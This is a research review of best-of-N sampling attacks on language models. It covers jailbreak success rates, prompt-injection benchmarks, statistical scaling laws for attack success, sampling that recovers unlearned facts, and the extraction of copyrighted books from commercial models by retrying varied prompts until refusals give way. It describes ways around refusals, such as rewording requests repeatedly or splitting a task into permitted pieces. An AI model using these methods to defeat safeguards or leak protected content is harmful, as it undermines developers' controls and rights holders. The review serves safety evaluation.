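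Some kinds of training make varying the wording of a prompt much less effective. Hughes and colleagues succeeded on 94% of requests to an ordinary Llama model but on 52% with a version of Llama 3 8B that had a defence called circuit breakers. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same sampling method, with up to 7,200 attempts, to two small open models. A new form of refusal training cut the success rate from 98.0% to 14.0% on Llama 2 7B and from 82.0% to 12.0% on Gemma 2 2B. With one of the rival training methods, increasing the number of attempts from 1,200 to 7,200 raised the rate on Llama only from 17.3% to 22.0%. Many attempts therefore do not guarantee a high success rate, at least for models of this size and this way of varying the prompt.

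### The models of 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 1, 2026) reports that, with the extra production safeguards off, the model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests sent through the API, and to 99.53% when given the standing instructions it receives on claude.ai. The requests covered 16 policy areas in seven languages, and Anthropic graded the responses strictly. Many of the failing responses through the API discouraged drug use but included procedural detail.

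Neither figure shows how much repeated sampling would obtain, because that depends on how the failures are spread across requests. If the website's 0.47% failure rate were the chance of success on every attempt at every request, 100 attempts would succeed at least once on 38% of requests. If instead 0.47% of requests always succeeded and the rest never did, 100 attempts would still succeed on only 0.47%.

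Gray Swan, an outside security firm, came closer to measuring persistence when it attacked Fable 5.1 with the model's cybersecurity safeguards on. Its automated attacker tried to extract information on 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use questions (those whose answers have both legitimate and harmful uses). The attacker obtained useful information on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones.

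Another firm, Trajectory Labs, sent more than 6,500 requests over about 74 hours and never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In ten sessions, its testers split a task into pieces that Anthropic's policy allows. Four of those sessions produced an exploit, but a weaker model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic does not count these as failures of the safeguards. Hughes and colleagues counted a relevant fragment as a success, so some of these sessions might have met their standard. The 2024 and 2026 results therefore differ in what they measure as well as in the models tested.

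Anthropic publishes success rates by number of attempts for prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides an instruction in an email, web page or file that the model will read while doing a task for a user. The attacker wants the model to take an action, such as forwarding private messages, so the results show how well safeguards withstand repeated attempts but not how much refused content a user could extract.

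The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Gray Swan benchmark results for that 2025 model, and VentureBeat reports them for Claude Opus 4.6, from a February 2026 system card. The other rows below come from a newer Gray Swan benchmark of 37 scenarios. Gray Swan ran it on the Claude models with Anthropic's general blocking filters on but without Anthropic's special protection against prompt injection.

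| Model and test | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | Most attempts reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, earlier benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63% at 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | not given | 78.6% at 200 |
| Claude Fable 5, newer benchmark | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% at 15 |
| Claude Opus 5, newer benchmark | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% at 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, newer benchmark | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% at 15 |

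On the newer benchmark, Gemini 3.7 Flash did best among other developers' models, at 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Only rows from the same benchmark are comparable, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against combining success rates into one curve unless the attacks, judges and sampling rules match. Developers also report unevenly. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*, OpenAI's April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 gives a robustness score for known attacks on one type of tool. The Fable 5.1 figures are for an older model, since Anthropic announced its successor on November 9 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

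A harder test in the September card gave an attacker 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan had trained this attacker on the same scenarios, an advantage real attackers would rarely have. It succeeded in 56.87% of its attempts on Fable 5.1 and at least once in 38 of the 40 scenarios. When Anthropic switched on probes that inspect outside material before the model acts on it, the success rate per attempt fell to 12.80%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 scenarios. A safeguard that cuts the success rate per attempt by more than three-quarters can therefore make little difference to an attacker with 200 attempts.

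A cybersecurity filter had sent about 64% of the attacker's requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5.1. Without the probes, every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, and none succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered.

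## How does the chance of success grow with the number of samples?

On a single request, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)^N, which shrinks by the same factor with every further hundred attempts. Across a whole test set, the share of requests without a single success falls more slowly. When Hughes and colleagues varied the wording of their requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 58.8% of the requests had no success after 100 attempts. If every request had had the same p, that share would have fallen to 0.588^10, or about 0.5%, after 1,000 attempts. It was actually 37.3%, and still 22.0% after 10,000 attempts.

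### A power law across requests

One formula describes most of the curves that Hughes and colleagues measured:

−ln(ASR@N) = c · N^(−s).

ASR@N is the attack success rate after N attempts, and c and s are constants fitted for each model. The formula is a power law, so multiplying N by ten always multiplies −ln(ASR@N) by the same factor. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, −ln(ASR@N) is 0.887 at 100 attempts, 0.467 at 1,000 and 0.248 at 10,000. Each value is about 0.53 times the one before, so s is about 0.28. When the success rate is close to 100%, −ln(ASR@N) almost equals the share of requests for which no attempt has succeeded, and the formula then describes how slowly that share shrinks.

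The exponent s was similar for many of the models, while c varied considerably. GPT-4o did slightly worse at refusing than a power law would predict. The success rates for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 seemed to level off at large N, but Hughes and colleagues attributed this to the flagged answers that reviewers later rejected.

They also used the formula to forecast success rates. For text, they predicted the rate at 10,000 attempts from the first 1,000, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. The average error across text, images and speech was 4.6 points. However, the forecasts were consistently too low for models that ended with high success rates, and in a safety test, underestimating the success rate is more dangerous than overestimating it.

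### Why the average falls so slowly

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, asked how exponential curves for single requests can average to a power law. Using the data of Hughes and colleagues and the mathematics results of Brown and colleagues, they first confirmed that the curves for single requests are exponential, even for the models whose average follows a power law.

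This happens because p differs between requests. The easy ones succeed early, so most of the requests still failing after N attempts have a p of roughly 1/N or less. How fast the average failure rate falls therefore depends on how many requests have a p that close to zero.

This can be made exact. For small p, (1 − p)^N is close to exp(−Np). Suppose that the density of p across requests behaves like C · p^(s−1) near zero. The average share of failures at large N is then

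∫ exp(−Np) · C · p^(s−1) dp = C · Γ(s) · N^(−s),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. Schaeffer and colleagues prove this and, under mild conditions, the converse, so a lasting power law with exponent s requires a density of this shape near zero. If p is spread evenly between 0 and some maximum, s is 1, and ten times as many attempts leave a tenth of the failures. A smaller s means that more requests crowd towards zero and the average falls more slowly.

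Schaeffer and colleagues' account also explains why success on Llama 3 8B rose faster than any power law. They note that every request to that model succeeded within the sampling budget (Hughes and colleagues report a little less than 100% after human review). The set had no very hard requests to slow the rise in the average success rate.

So s depends on the list of requests as much as on the model. A list of only borderline requests would give the same model a much steeper curve. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that power laws appear partly because benchmark designers choose problems with a wide spread of difficulty, and partly because neat patterns are more likely to interest researchers.

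### The result for a Beta distribution

Turning this into numbers requires assuming a distribution for p. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the Beta distribution in a forecasting method called SABER. The Beta(a, b) distribution has a density proportional to p^(a−1) · (1 − p)^(b−1) and an average of a/(a + b). Its density near zero behaves like p^(a−1), so a takes the place of the exponent s.

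Let B(a, b) be the integral of p^(a−1) · (1 − p)^(b−1) from 0 to 1, which equals Γ(a)Γ(b)/Γ(a + b). Multiplying the density by (1 − p)^N only changes b to b + N, so the average share of unbroken requests is

1 − ASR@N = B(a, b + N)/B(a, b) = [Γ(a + b)/Γ(b)] · [Γ(b + N)/Γ(a + b + N)].

This is exact. At large N the second bracket approaches N^(−a). (For a = 1, it is simply 1/(b + N).) The share still unbroken is therefore approximately

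Γ(a + b)/Γ(b) · N^(−a).

If a = 0.5 and b = 9.5, the average p is 5% and the constant Γ(10)/Γ(9.5) is about 3.04. The table compares the exact success rates for these values with those of a test set in which every request has p = 5%.

| Attempts per request | p follows Beta(0.5, 9.5) | p = 5% for every request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 31% | 40% |
| 100 | 71% | 99.4% |
| 1,000 | 90% | over 99.99% |
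| 10,000 | 97% | over 99.99% |

A test with one attempt per request cannot distinguish the two cases. Hard requests account for nearly all of the difference between them. In the Beta case, about 11% of requests have a p below 0.001, and about 10% of requests still have no success after 1,000 attempts. The approximation is close by 100 attempts, where it gives a success rate of 69.6%. Halving the share of requests with no success takes 2^(1/a) times as many attempts, or four times as many for a = 0.5 and sixteen times as many for a = 0.25.

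Two attack methods can have different values of a, so comparing them on one attempt per request may also give the wrong ranking. Feng and colleagues tested random changes of wording and a model trained to write attack text against GPT-4.1-mini. The random changes did worse at one attempt but had overtaken the trained attacker by 15 attempts. At 1,000 attempts, the random changes succeeded on 92.6% of requests and the trained attacker on 75.2%.

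### How far a small sample can predict

SABER estimates a and b from the number of successes per request in a small sample. It then predicts the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts by multiplying the measured share after n attempts by (n/N)^a. Feng and colleagues tested this with 159 requests on all twelve combinations of three attack methods, two target models and two automatic graders. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points.

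The simple alternative estimates each request's p as its observed success rate and inserts that into 1 − (1 − p)^N. Its average error was 12.04 points, mostly because of requests with no success in 100 attempts. The simple method assigns these requests p = 0, which means they would never succeed however many samples were drawn. Under the Beta model, some of these requests have a small but nonzero p.

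In five of the twelve combinations, the true success rate at 1,000 attempts was above 98%, so forecasting them was fairly easy. For the other seven, SABER's average error was 2.3 percentage points. Its largest error was 6 points, on random changes of wording against GPT-4.1-mini, where it predicted 82.5% and the measured rate was 88.6%. When SABER had 40 requests to learn from instead of 159, its average error rose from 1.7 to 2.9 points.

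*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) had earlier proposed much the same method, and it explains why fitting a straight line to the logarithms is unreliable. The success rates at 10, 20 and 50 attempts all come from the same draws, so they are not independent measurements, and some are noisier than others. A small sample can also give the wrong slope for large N. For example, if the unbroken share after N attempts is 0.9/N^0.8 + 0.05/N^0.1, the first term dominates at small N, and a line through the values at N = 1 and N = 10 predicts that 0.13% will remain unbroken at 10,000 attempts. The true figure is 2%, almost all of it from the second term.

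In Kazdan and colleagues' tests, straight-line fits often predicted success rates above 100%. This criticism doesn't apply to Hughes and colleagues' formula, which can never exceed 100%, but their other criticisms do. Kazdan and colleagues also criticise Schaeffer and colleagues' method of estimating the distribution of p, which sorts the observed rates into bins and tends to underestimate success at large N.

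Their method gives the next draw to whichever problem has the fewest successes so far, because easy problems provide almost no information about success at large N. For a simpler estimator, they show that the best number of draws for a problem is proportional to the square root of p(1 − p)^(2N−1), where p is the chance that a single draw succeeds. This is largest at p = 1/(2N), so to predict success at 10,000 attempts, problems that succeed about once in 20,000 draws should ideally get the most draws. Nobody knows beforehand which problems those are, so the method can only approximate this allocation. Across the models and datasets they tested, its predictions were closer than those of the alternatives to the results of actually making 10,000 draws per problem.

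These forecasts assume that attempts are independent, with a fixed p for each request, which would not hold if an attacker learned from each refusal. The forecasts also extend only about one or two powers of ten beyond the data, and Kazdan and colleagues point out that AI companies would need to forecast several powers of ten further.

A Beta distribution also implies that every request eventually succeeds. This may not be true of a deployed system, where a filter or a truncation rule can make p exactly zero. In Feng and colleagues' extension for this case, the success rate levels off at 1 − π, where π is the share of requests that can never succeed. But π is very hard to estimate from a small sample, because a few hundred failures look the same whether p is zero or one in a million.

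### Does growth switch from slow to exponential?

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report that the power law can give way to something much faster. They compared plain requests with requests to which an automated method had added text designed to weaken refusals. Without the added text, or when it had little effect, they found the familiar power law. When it had a strong effect, the share of unbroken requests fell roughly as

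C · N^(−ν) · exp(−μN).

They derive this from an assumption about the most resistant requests. Let p_min be the lowest value that p can approach. If p_min is zero, μ is also zero and a power law remains. If p_min is positive, then μ = −ln(1 − p_min), and the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially even for the most resistant request. With p_min = 0.01, the exponential factor is 0.37 after 100 attempts and about 0.00004 after 1,000, so the switch from a power law to exponential decay comes at around 1/p_min attempts.

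In Halder and colleagues' view, the outcome depends on how strong the attack is relative to the safety training. Under attack, the curve for a stronger model, which they label GPT-Turbo-4.5, stayed close to a power law, while the curve for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, departed from it substantially.

The theorem seems sound, but almost any test set will satisfy its assumption. A finite list of requests has a hardest one, and unless the p of that request is zero, it sets a lower limit for the list, whether or not a limit exists for harmful requests in general. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) makes this objection. Once N is well above 1/p for the hardest request, that request accounts for nearly all the remaining failures, and the average failure rate must fall exponentially.

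To test this, Biroli made up to 10,000 attempts at each of 400 harmful requests and then recalculated the curve for random subsets of the requests. Each subset's curve followed the full population's until the subset's hardest request dominated it, and then fell exponentially. This fall began later in larger subsets. A lower limit on p would eventually stop this delay from growing, but the delay kept growing up to 400 requests.

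The choice of grader mattered even more. On Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open model, a lenient automatic grader found at least 90 successes in 10,000 attempts for every request, which puts the switch at around 100 attempts. With a stricter grader, five requests never succeeded, and the fitted model puts the switch at about 20,000 attempts. People who checked a sample of the answers without knowing the labels judged 14% of the lenient grader's successes to be harmful, compared with 79% of the stricter grader's.

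Grading error alone could therefore produce a switch to an exponential fall. If the judge wrongly counts 1% of failed attempts as successes, every request appears to have a p of at least 0.01, and the measured chance that all attempts fail drops exponentially from about 100 attempts on. Halder and colleagues used a language model, Mistral-7B, as their judge.

Biroli's experiments do not directly refute Halder and colleagues, though, because they used random noise. The switch in Halder and colleagues' study came from optimised attack text, which Biroli excludes from the theory. Both accounts also predict that a strong attack on a weak model will show the exponential fall soonest, because raising the p of the hardest request makes the switch happen after few enough samples for the experiment to observe it.

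### Biroli's barrier model

Biroli also rejects the fixed exponent. The proposed alternative borrows from the physics of particles that escape over an energy barrier with the help of heat. It separates two kinds of attempt that a single count N mixes together, namely trying a new wording and drawing again on the same one. For a given request and wording, the chance that one draw succeeds is

p = exp(−α − η/T),

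or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. Here α is a barrier that belongs to the request and is the same for all its wordings. The second barrier, η, is drawn afresh for each wording, and T is the temperature of sampling.

The random barrier η follows an exponential distribution with rate β, which also depends on the request. Averaged over wordings, the request's success probability is exp(−α) · βT/(1 + βT). Across requests, α and ln β follow normal distributions. The model's five parameters are the means and spreads of these two quantities and the correlation between them.

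With N wordings and M draws on each, a request stays unbroken with probability

[average over wordings of (1 − p)^M]^N.

Suppose that one wording in a hundred works 30% of the time and the rest never work. Drawing a hundred times with one random wording has about a 1% chance of success, because that wording probably never works. Drawing once with each of a hundred different random wordings has a 26% chance. Biroli proves that, for the same total number of draws, new wordings are never worse than repeats. This agrees with the large gap that Hughes and colleagues measured between varied and unchanged requests.

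Raising the temperature reduces only the part of the barrier set by η, so it increases p less than it would if the whole barrier shrank. With α = 2 and η = 3, p rises from 0.0067 at T = 1 to 0.030 at T = 2. If the whole barrier shrank, p would rise to 0.082. Biroli fitted the model at T = 1 and predicted the results at four other temperatures between 0.5 and 1.5. The errors were 3.7 to 7.5 times smaller than those of a version in which temperature affects the whole barrier.

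Biroli also found some sign of η inside the model. A linear readout of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's internal state, taken after the model had processed a reworded request but before it generated any output, explained 69% of the variation in how well different wordings of the same request worked. This is a useful addition because Hughes and colleagues had found no pattern in which wordings succeed, but it required access to the model's internals.

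The exponent drifts because of how p varies between requests. In Biroli's model, ln p is approximately normally distributed, which gives far fewer extremely hard requests than a Beta distribution would. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the fitted mean of −ln p is 4.40, with a standard deviation of 1.76. About 45% of requests have a p below 0.01, 7.7% are below 0.001 and 0.3% are below 0.0001. The requests that still haven't succeeded after N attempts are roughly those with a p below 1/N. Going from 100 to 1,000 attempts therefore reduces their number about sixfold, and going from 1,000 to 10,000 reduces it about 25-fold. Under a power law, the two reductions would be equal.

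Biroli fitted the five parameters to results from 100 wordings per request and predicted the share of requests still unbroken after up to 10,000 wordings. On the two Qwen models tested with that many wordings, the prediction was typically off by a factor of 1.2. A SABER-style Beta fit was off by a factor of 1.7 on the smaller model and almost 2 on the larger. Biroli's prediction was also more accurate than the Beta fit's with the stricter grader and on requests not used in the fit.

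This is good evidence against a constant exponent for these two models, but weaker evidence against SABER than it seems, because Biroli measures errors as ratios and Feng and colleagues measure them in percentage points. If 0.2% of requests remain unbroken and the forecast is 0.4%, the error is a factor of two on Biroli's measure and 0.2 percentage points on Feng and colleagues'. On the smaller Qwen model, the two forecasts were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts. By then the unbroken share was below 0.1%, which is less than half a request out of 400.

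The study covers only open language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Most of its runs added noise to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, which users of a commercial service cannot do. Biroli set the noise for each model so that a typical request succeeded in 1% to 5% of attempts. A smaller run that randomly changed letters in the prompt supported the same form of statistical model but gave different parameter values. The five numbers therefore describe a language model under one kind of variation, as judged by one grader.

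### Data that would decide it

Testing more requests would help more than making more attempts at each one. Under the fit for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the hardest of 400 requests should succeed about once in 11,000 attempts, and the hardest of 10,000 requests about once in 57,000. If Halder and colleagues are right about a lower limit, the hardest request should stop getting harder as the list grows. A longer list would also help to choose between the Beta distribution and Biroli's. Biroli's fit predicts that after 10,000 attempts at each request, about 30 out of 10,000 requests would still not have succeeded, compared with roughly one out of 400, which is too few to show much about the shape of the curve.

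The experiment would have to test both random variation and the optimised attack text that Halder and colleagues used, on the same requests and models. It could save most of its draws by moving on from easy requests early, as Kazdan and colleagues do. People would need to check the successes on the hardest requests, where a few false positives can make p appear to have a lower limit when it doesn't. At least one of the models should be a current commercial system with its filters on, because the share of requests with p = 0 may matter more there than the shape of the distribution above it.

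## Can sampling bring back erased knowledge and memorised text?

Sampling can recover facts that developers have trained a model to forget, although some of the recovered answers are probably guesses. It has also helped researchers extract nearly all of a copyrighted novel from a commercial model. Success is easier to judge here than with refused content, because researchers already have the missing fact or text and can compare each sample with it.

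### Why a greedy test misses what remains

Unlearning uses a forget set of examples the model should lose and a retain set of examples it should keep. Training makes the answers in the forget set less likely and is meant to leave the rest unchanged. Researchers then usually test the model with greedy decoding, which gives one answer per question by always choosing the most likely token. The model passes if another token has become the most likely at even one point in the correct answer. The correct token may still have a probability of 20% there, so sampling can still produce it.

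*Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan et al., 2025) describes a model that had unlearned the price of a practical driving test in Northern Ireland, £45.50. After the pound sign, the correct next digit had an average probability of only 18%, while later characters had 64% and 86%. These averages seem to rest on just two revealing answers among 500 samples, but they fit Qi and colleagues' finding that the obstacle to getting past a refusal also lay mostly at the start of the answer.

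Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) used sampling to test unlearning in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*. One model was a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. Under greedy decoding, it seemed to have retained nothing about Harry Potter. Scholten and colleagues sampled answers repeatedly, counted those that contained the relevant keyword, and calculated an upper limit on the probability that the next answer would contain it. For 38% of the questions, this limit was above 10%.

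An upper limit is weak evidence by itself, because it is high whenever there are few samples. However, a question with no revealing answers gets the lowest possible limit for its number of samples, and most questions had limits below 10%. If every question had the same number of samples, each question in the 38% must have produced the keyword at least once.

### The most revealing of k answers

Reisizadeh and colleagues wanted to know what a persistent user would obtain. They score each answer from 0 to 1 by how much of the forgotten information it reveals, and define

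leak@k = average of max(S₁, …, S_k),

where S₁ to S_k are the scores of k independent answers to the same question. The metric is the expected score of the most revealing answer. If every score is either 0 or 1, it equals coverage, the share of questions with at least one revealing answer in k draws. The researchers sampled 200 answers per question and used an unbiased estimator to calculate leak@k for k up to 128.

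The experiments used three benchmarks. TOFU consists of facts about 200 invented authors, and the model must forget 20 of these authors, which gives 400 test questions. MUSE-News has 100 questions about BBC articles. The third is the biology part of WMDP, which tests hazardous knowledge. All the models were small, with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

The researchers tested eight existing unlearning methods on TOFU, six on MUSE-News and two on WMDP. GradDiff directly lowers the probability of the answers in the forget set. RMU disturbs the model's internal representation of the forgotten material. NPO penalises an answer according to r, the ratio of its current probability to its original one. The penalty is (2/b) · ln(1 + r^b), where b is a constant, and it pushes the log-probability of the answer down with a force of 2r^b/(1 + r^b). At the start, r and the force are both 1. With b = 0.5, the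 value that Reisizadeh and colleagues list for TOFU, the force drops to 0.18 once the answer is a hundred times less likely than it was originally. This weakening may explain some of the probability that remains.

The table shows how often models revealed the forgotten TOFU facts, as judged by a program that checks whether an answer implies the correct one. The sampled answers were generated at a temperature of 1 with no truncation.

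| Model | Greedy decoding | 1 draw | 16 draws | 128 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 34.3% | 28.8% | 72.3% | 88.6% |
| Never trained on the facts | 8.3% | 16.9% | 44.7% | 62.2% |
| GradDiff | 29.5% | 26.1% | 65.3% | 83.5% |
| NPO | 19.0% | 20.6% | 55.8% | 74.5% |
| NPO with entropy penalty | 25.2% | 24.6% | 58.9% | 76.4% |
| BLUR-NPO | 9.5% | 10.9% | 37.3% | 55.2% |
| LoUK | not given | 4.9% | 28.8% | 60.2% |
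| PMC | not given | 1.0% | 7.0% | 14.9% |
| RULE with GradDiff | not given | 0.1% | 1.1% | 4.1% |

A single randomly sampled answer from the NPO model reveals the fact about as often as greedy decoding does, but not always on the same questions. Greedy decoding gave safe answers to 81% of the questions, and sampled answers to these revealed the fact 10.7% of the time. On the other 19%, where greedy decoding revealed the fact, sampled answers did so only 62.4% of the time. These two differences nearly cancel, so an average over single answers doesn't show how much more a user can obtain by asking again.

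In Reisizadeh and colleagues' figures, LoUK reveals less than half as much as BLUR-NPO in one draw but more in 128. This is an exception to their claim that the ranking of the methods hardly depends on k, the number of draws. As with refused content, a test with one attempt per question can favour the method that reveals more under repeated sampling.

The entropy penalty in the table comes from Scholten and colleagues. It trains the model to concentrate its probability on a few answers to the forget questions, so that sampling behaves more like greedy decoding. They reported that it sharply reduced leakage on a different small model, especially if the system also switched to temperature 0 whenever the model was confident. Reisizadeh and colleagues, who do not mention the temperature switch, found that the penalty did not improve on plain NPO.

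The top-p threshold mattered more than the temperature. With a threshold of 0.2, leakage on TOFU barely grew with k even at temperature 1, but without top-p truncation it grew even at temperature 0.2. A threshold of 0.2 keeps only the most likely token whenever that token has a probability of at least 20%, so decoding becomes almost greedy.

### Remembered or guessed?

The table's second row matters most for interpreting the others. That model had never seen the facts about the 20 authors, yet for 62.2% of the questions the program accepted at least one of its answers within 128 draws. Some of these answers were presumably lucky guesses, because a question about an author's genre has a limited number of plausible answers. Others may have been wrong answers that the program accepted by mistake, since it had 128 chances to do so on each question.

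So at most the difference between 62.2% and the 88.6% scored before unlearning is clear evidence of learned facts. GradDiff removed about a fifth of this difference and NPO about half. BLUR-NPO scored below the model that had never seen the facts, so its total is no evidence that it remembered any of them.

The BLUR-NPO model may still have remembered some of the facts. When it was asked for the main subject of one invented author's books, the most revealing of its 128 sampled answers was the correct one, leadership. The closest answer from the model without the facts was psychology. A better test would measure, for every question, whether the correct answer is more probable after unlearning than in a model that never learned it.

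The paper's opening example needs the same check. A news article reported that bus route 669 would replace route 666 to Hel, in Poland. Asked for the new number under greedy decoding, a model unlearned with BLUR-NPO responded with a prayer, and one unlearned with GradDiff wrote that the BBC is not responsible for external sites. Within 64 draws, both gave 669, but so did the model that had never trained on the article. A number close to 666 is a natural guess for its replacement, and other articles may have helped. The example therefore shows that greedy decoding can miss an answer that repeated sampling finds, but not that the answer survived unlearning.

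Reisizadeh and colleagues score each response by the share of the correct answer's words that it contains. On MUSE-News as a whole, the best score in 128 draws averaged 0.93 for GradDiff, 0.94 for NPO and 0.79 for BLUR-NPO. They do not list the untrained model's score with these figures, and in three of their printed examples that model also eventually produced the right number.

On WMDP, the RMU model leaked more with more draws, but guessing alone would also raise measured leakage on multiple-choice questions. Leakage also rose with more draws in a version without options, graded by a language model. The NPO model leaked nothing in this version, but only because it wrote gibberish. When the multiple-choice questions included "Sorry, I don't know the answer" as a fifth option, the NPO model chose it in 94.2% of cases.

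### Training on the leaks

Reisizadeh and colleagues' training method, RULE, uses repeated sampling to improve unlearning. After ordinary unlearning, the researchers sample 20 answers to each forget question in TOFU and keep those that reveal the fact. They add these answers to the forget set, train the model against them, and sample again, for three rounds in all. Standard methods train against one fixed wording of each answer, so the model can still produce the same fact in other words. RULE finds and suppresses many of those other wordings.

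On TOFU, RULE reduced leakage in 128 draws to 4.1%, and the model kept its performance on the retained facts. On MUSE-News, the score in 128 draws was still 0.68, better than BLUR-NPO's 0.79 but far from zero. Performance on the retained material also fell, from 0.32 before unlearning to 0.20. The paper gives no RULE result for WMDP.

The difference between the benchmarks probably has much to do with how the researchers trained and tested RULE. On TOFU, they trained it on the same 400 questions they used in the test, and the same program selected the training answers and scored the final ones. On MUSE-News, they generated new training questions and checked that none appeared in the test. The weaker MUSE-News result is therefore the better guide to what happens when somebody asks about a forgotten fact in a way the developers did not anticipate.

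RULE's 4.1% on TOFU is also far below the 62.2% of the model that never saw the facts. A model that had forgotten them would guess right more often, so RULE seems to have taught the model to avoid the correct answers. Avoidance may be enough for a developer who only needs to keep the facts out of the output. But a model must retain some trace of what it avoids, so RULE's low score is poor evidence of erasure. PMC, a later method by Scholten's group, also scored far below the model that never saw the facts, at 14.9%, but it lost more of the facts the model was meant to keep.

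### Measuring memorised text

Guessing is much less of a problem with long passages. Researchers usually test whether a model has memorised a text by giving it 50 tokens from a training document and checking whether greedy decoding produces the next 50 exactly. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) replaces this yes-or-no test with one that allows for repeated sampling.

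Let p be the probability that one draw reproduces the 50 tokens exactly, and let c be the required chance of success. The passage counts as extractable in n draws if the chance of at least one success, 1 − (1 − p)^n, is at least c. (Hayes and colleagues write p for the required chance and call the definition (n, p)-discoverable extraction.) Because the passage is known, one can calculate p without sampling, by feeding the passage to the model and multiplying the probabilities of each of the 50 tokens given the ones before it. Hayes and colleagues checked this on 250 passages by drawing 1,000 continuations of each, and the results matched. This method requires access to token probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide.

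In one example, greedy decoding by Pythia 12B, an open model, reproduced the first 36 tokens of a passage correctly. The correct 37th token was only the second most likely, so greedy decoding chose another and diverged from the passage. If it had chosen the correct token, it would have completed the passage. Random sampling produces the whole passage with a probability of 16.2%, so it takes about six draws on average to get the passage, and 17 draws give a 95% chance of getting it at least once.

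Hayes and colleagues applied the measure to 10,000 Enron emails that were in the training data of the Pythia models. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of them from Pythia 2.8B, while 9.04% were extractable with enough draws. For Pythia 12B, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. The share extractable by sampling has a ceiling because the researchers sampled only from the 40 most likely tokens at each step, which gives any passage containing a less likely token a probability of zero.

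Greedy decoding overstates the risk when someone makes only a few attempts. If extraction must have at least a 50% chance of success, sampling from Pythia 2.8B matches the greedy rate only after more than 17 draws. The two tests can also rank models differently. Greedy decoding extracted more from Pythia 1B than from GPT-Neo 1.3B, a similar open model, but sampling gave GPT-Neo the higher rate for every number of draws.

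To rule out chance, Hayes and colleagues repeated the measurement on 10,000 emails that were not in the training data. Only 0.3% of these had at least a 90% probability of being extracted in 500,000 draws, compared with 4.4% of the Enron emails. The unseen emails came from a spam collection, so they may be more or less predictable than Enron's. Still, the gap is large, and chance explains little of the Enron result, whereas it may explain most of the TOFU result.

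Other researchers have adopted the definition. *PrivacyGuard* (2025) includes it in a set of tools for privacy audits, and *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) extends it to models that do not generate text strictly from left to right.

### Books from commercial models

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to recover whole books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. For each book, they gave the model a short opening passage and asked it to continue word for word. If the reply contained, in one unbroken run, at least 60% of the text that should come next, they repeatedly asked for more without supplying any further text from the book.

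Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the opening request at once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers used the varied-prompt sampling method of Hughes and colleagues, making up to 10,000 attempts per book. The table gives the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The share recovered includes only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words that appear in the right order.

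| Model | Attempts to get started | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none beyond the first request | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | none beyond the first request | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |

The researchers selected among many attempts only to get the text started. They then asked for more at temperature 0, about 480 times in Claude's case, without choosing among alternative versions. Once Claude had begun, the book's own text was evidently the most likely continuation, so repeated sampling was needed to overcome the refusal but not to make up for weak memory.

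The number of attempts needed to start a book is a poor guide to how much text will follow. GPT-4.1 took 7,842 attempts to start *A Game of Thrones*, and nothing it then wrote was close enough to the book to count. Claude reached its best opening on the sixth attempt for six of the twelve books that it started, and on the 23rd for three others. Independent random changes would be unlikely to produce this pattern. The researchers probably tried the same sequence of changed wordings on each book, in which case a few wordings worked for many books. That would agree with Hughes and colleagues' controls, where the choice of wording mattered more than sampling again with the same wording.

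Refusals ended GPT-4.1's runs early, usually by the end of the first chapter. In a further experiment, the researchers started afresh at each chapter and retried refused requests. The same request often failed several times before it succeeded, and this procedure recovered more text. The 4.0% is therefore a lower limit on what GPT-4.1 had memorised.

Ahmed and colleagues tried thirteen books, eleven of them still in copyright in the United States, and most runs recovered 10% or less of the text. Claude reproduced at least 94% of each of four books, two of which were in copyright. These results come from favourable conditions, since the researchers adjusted the settings for each model and mostly reported the most productive run. They also chose mainly books that, according to *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), the open model Llama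 3.1 70B had heavily memorised. As a control, they added a novel published in July 2025, after all four models were trained, and none of the models could continue its opening.

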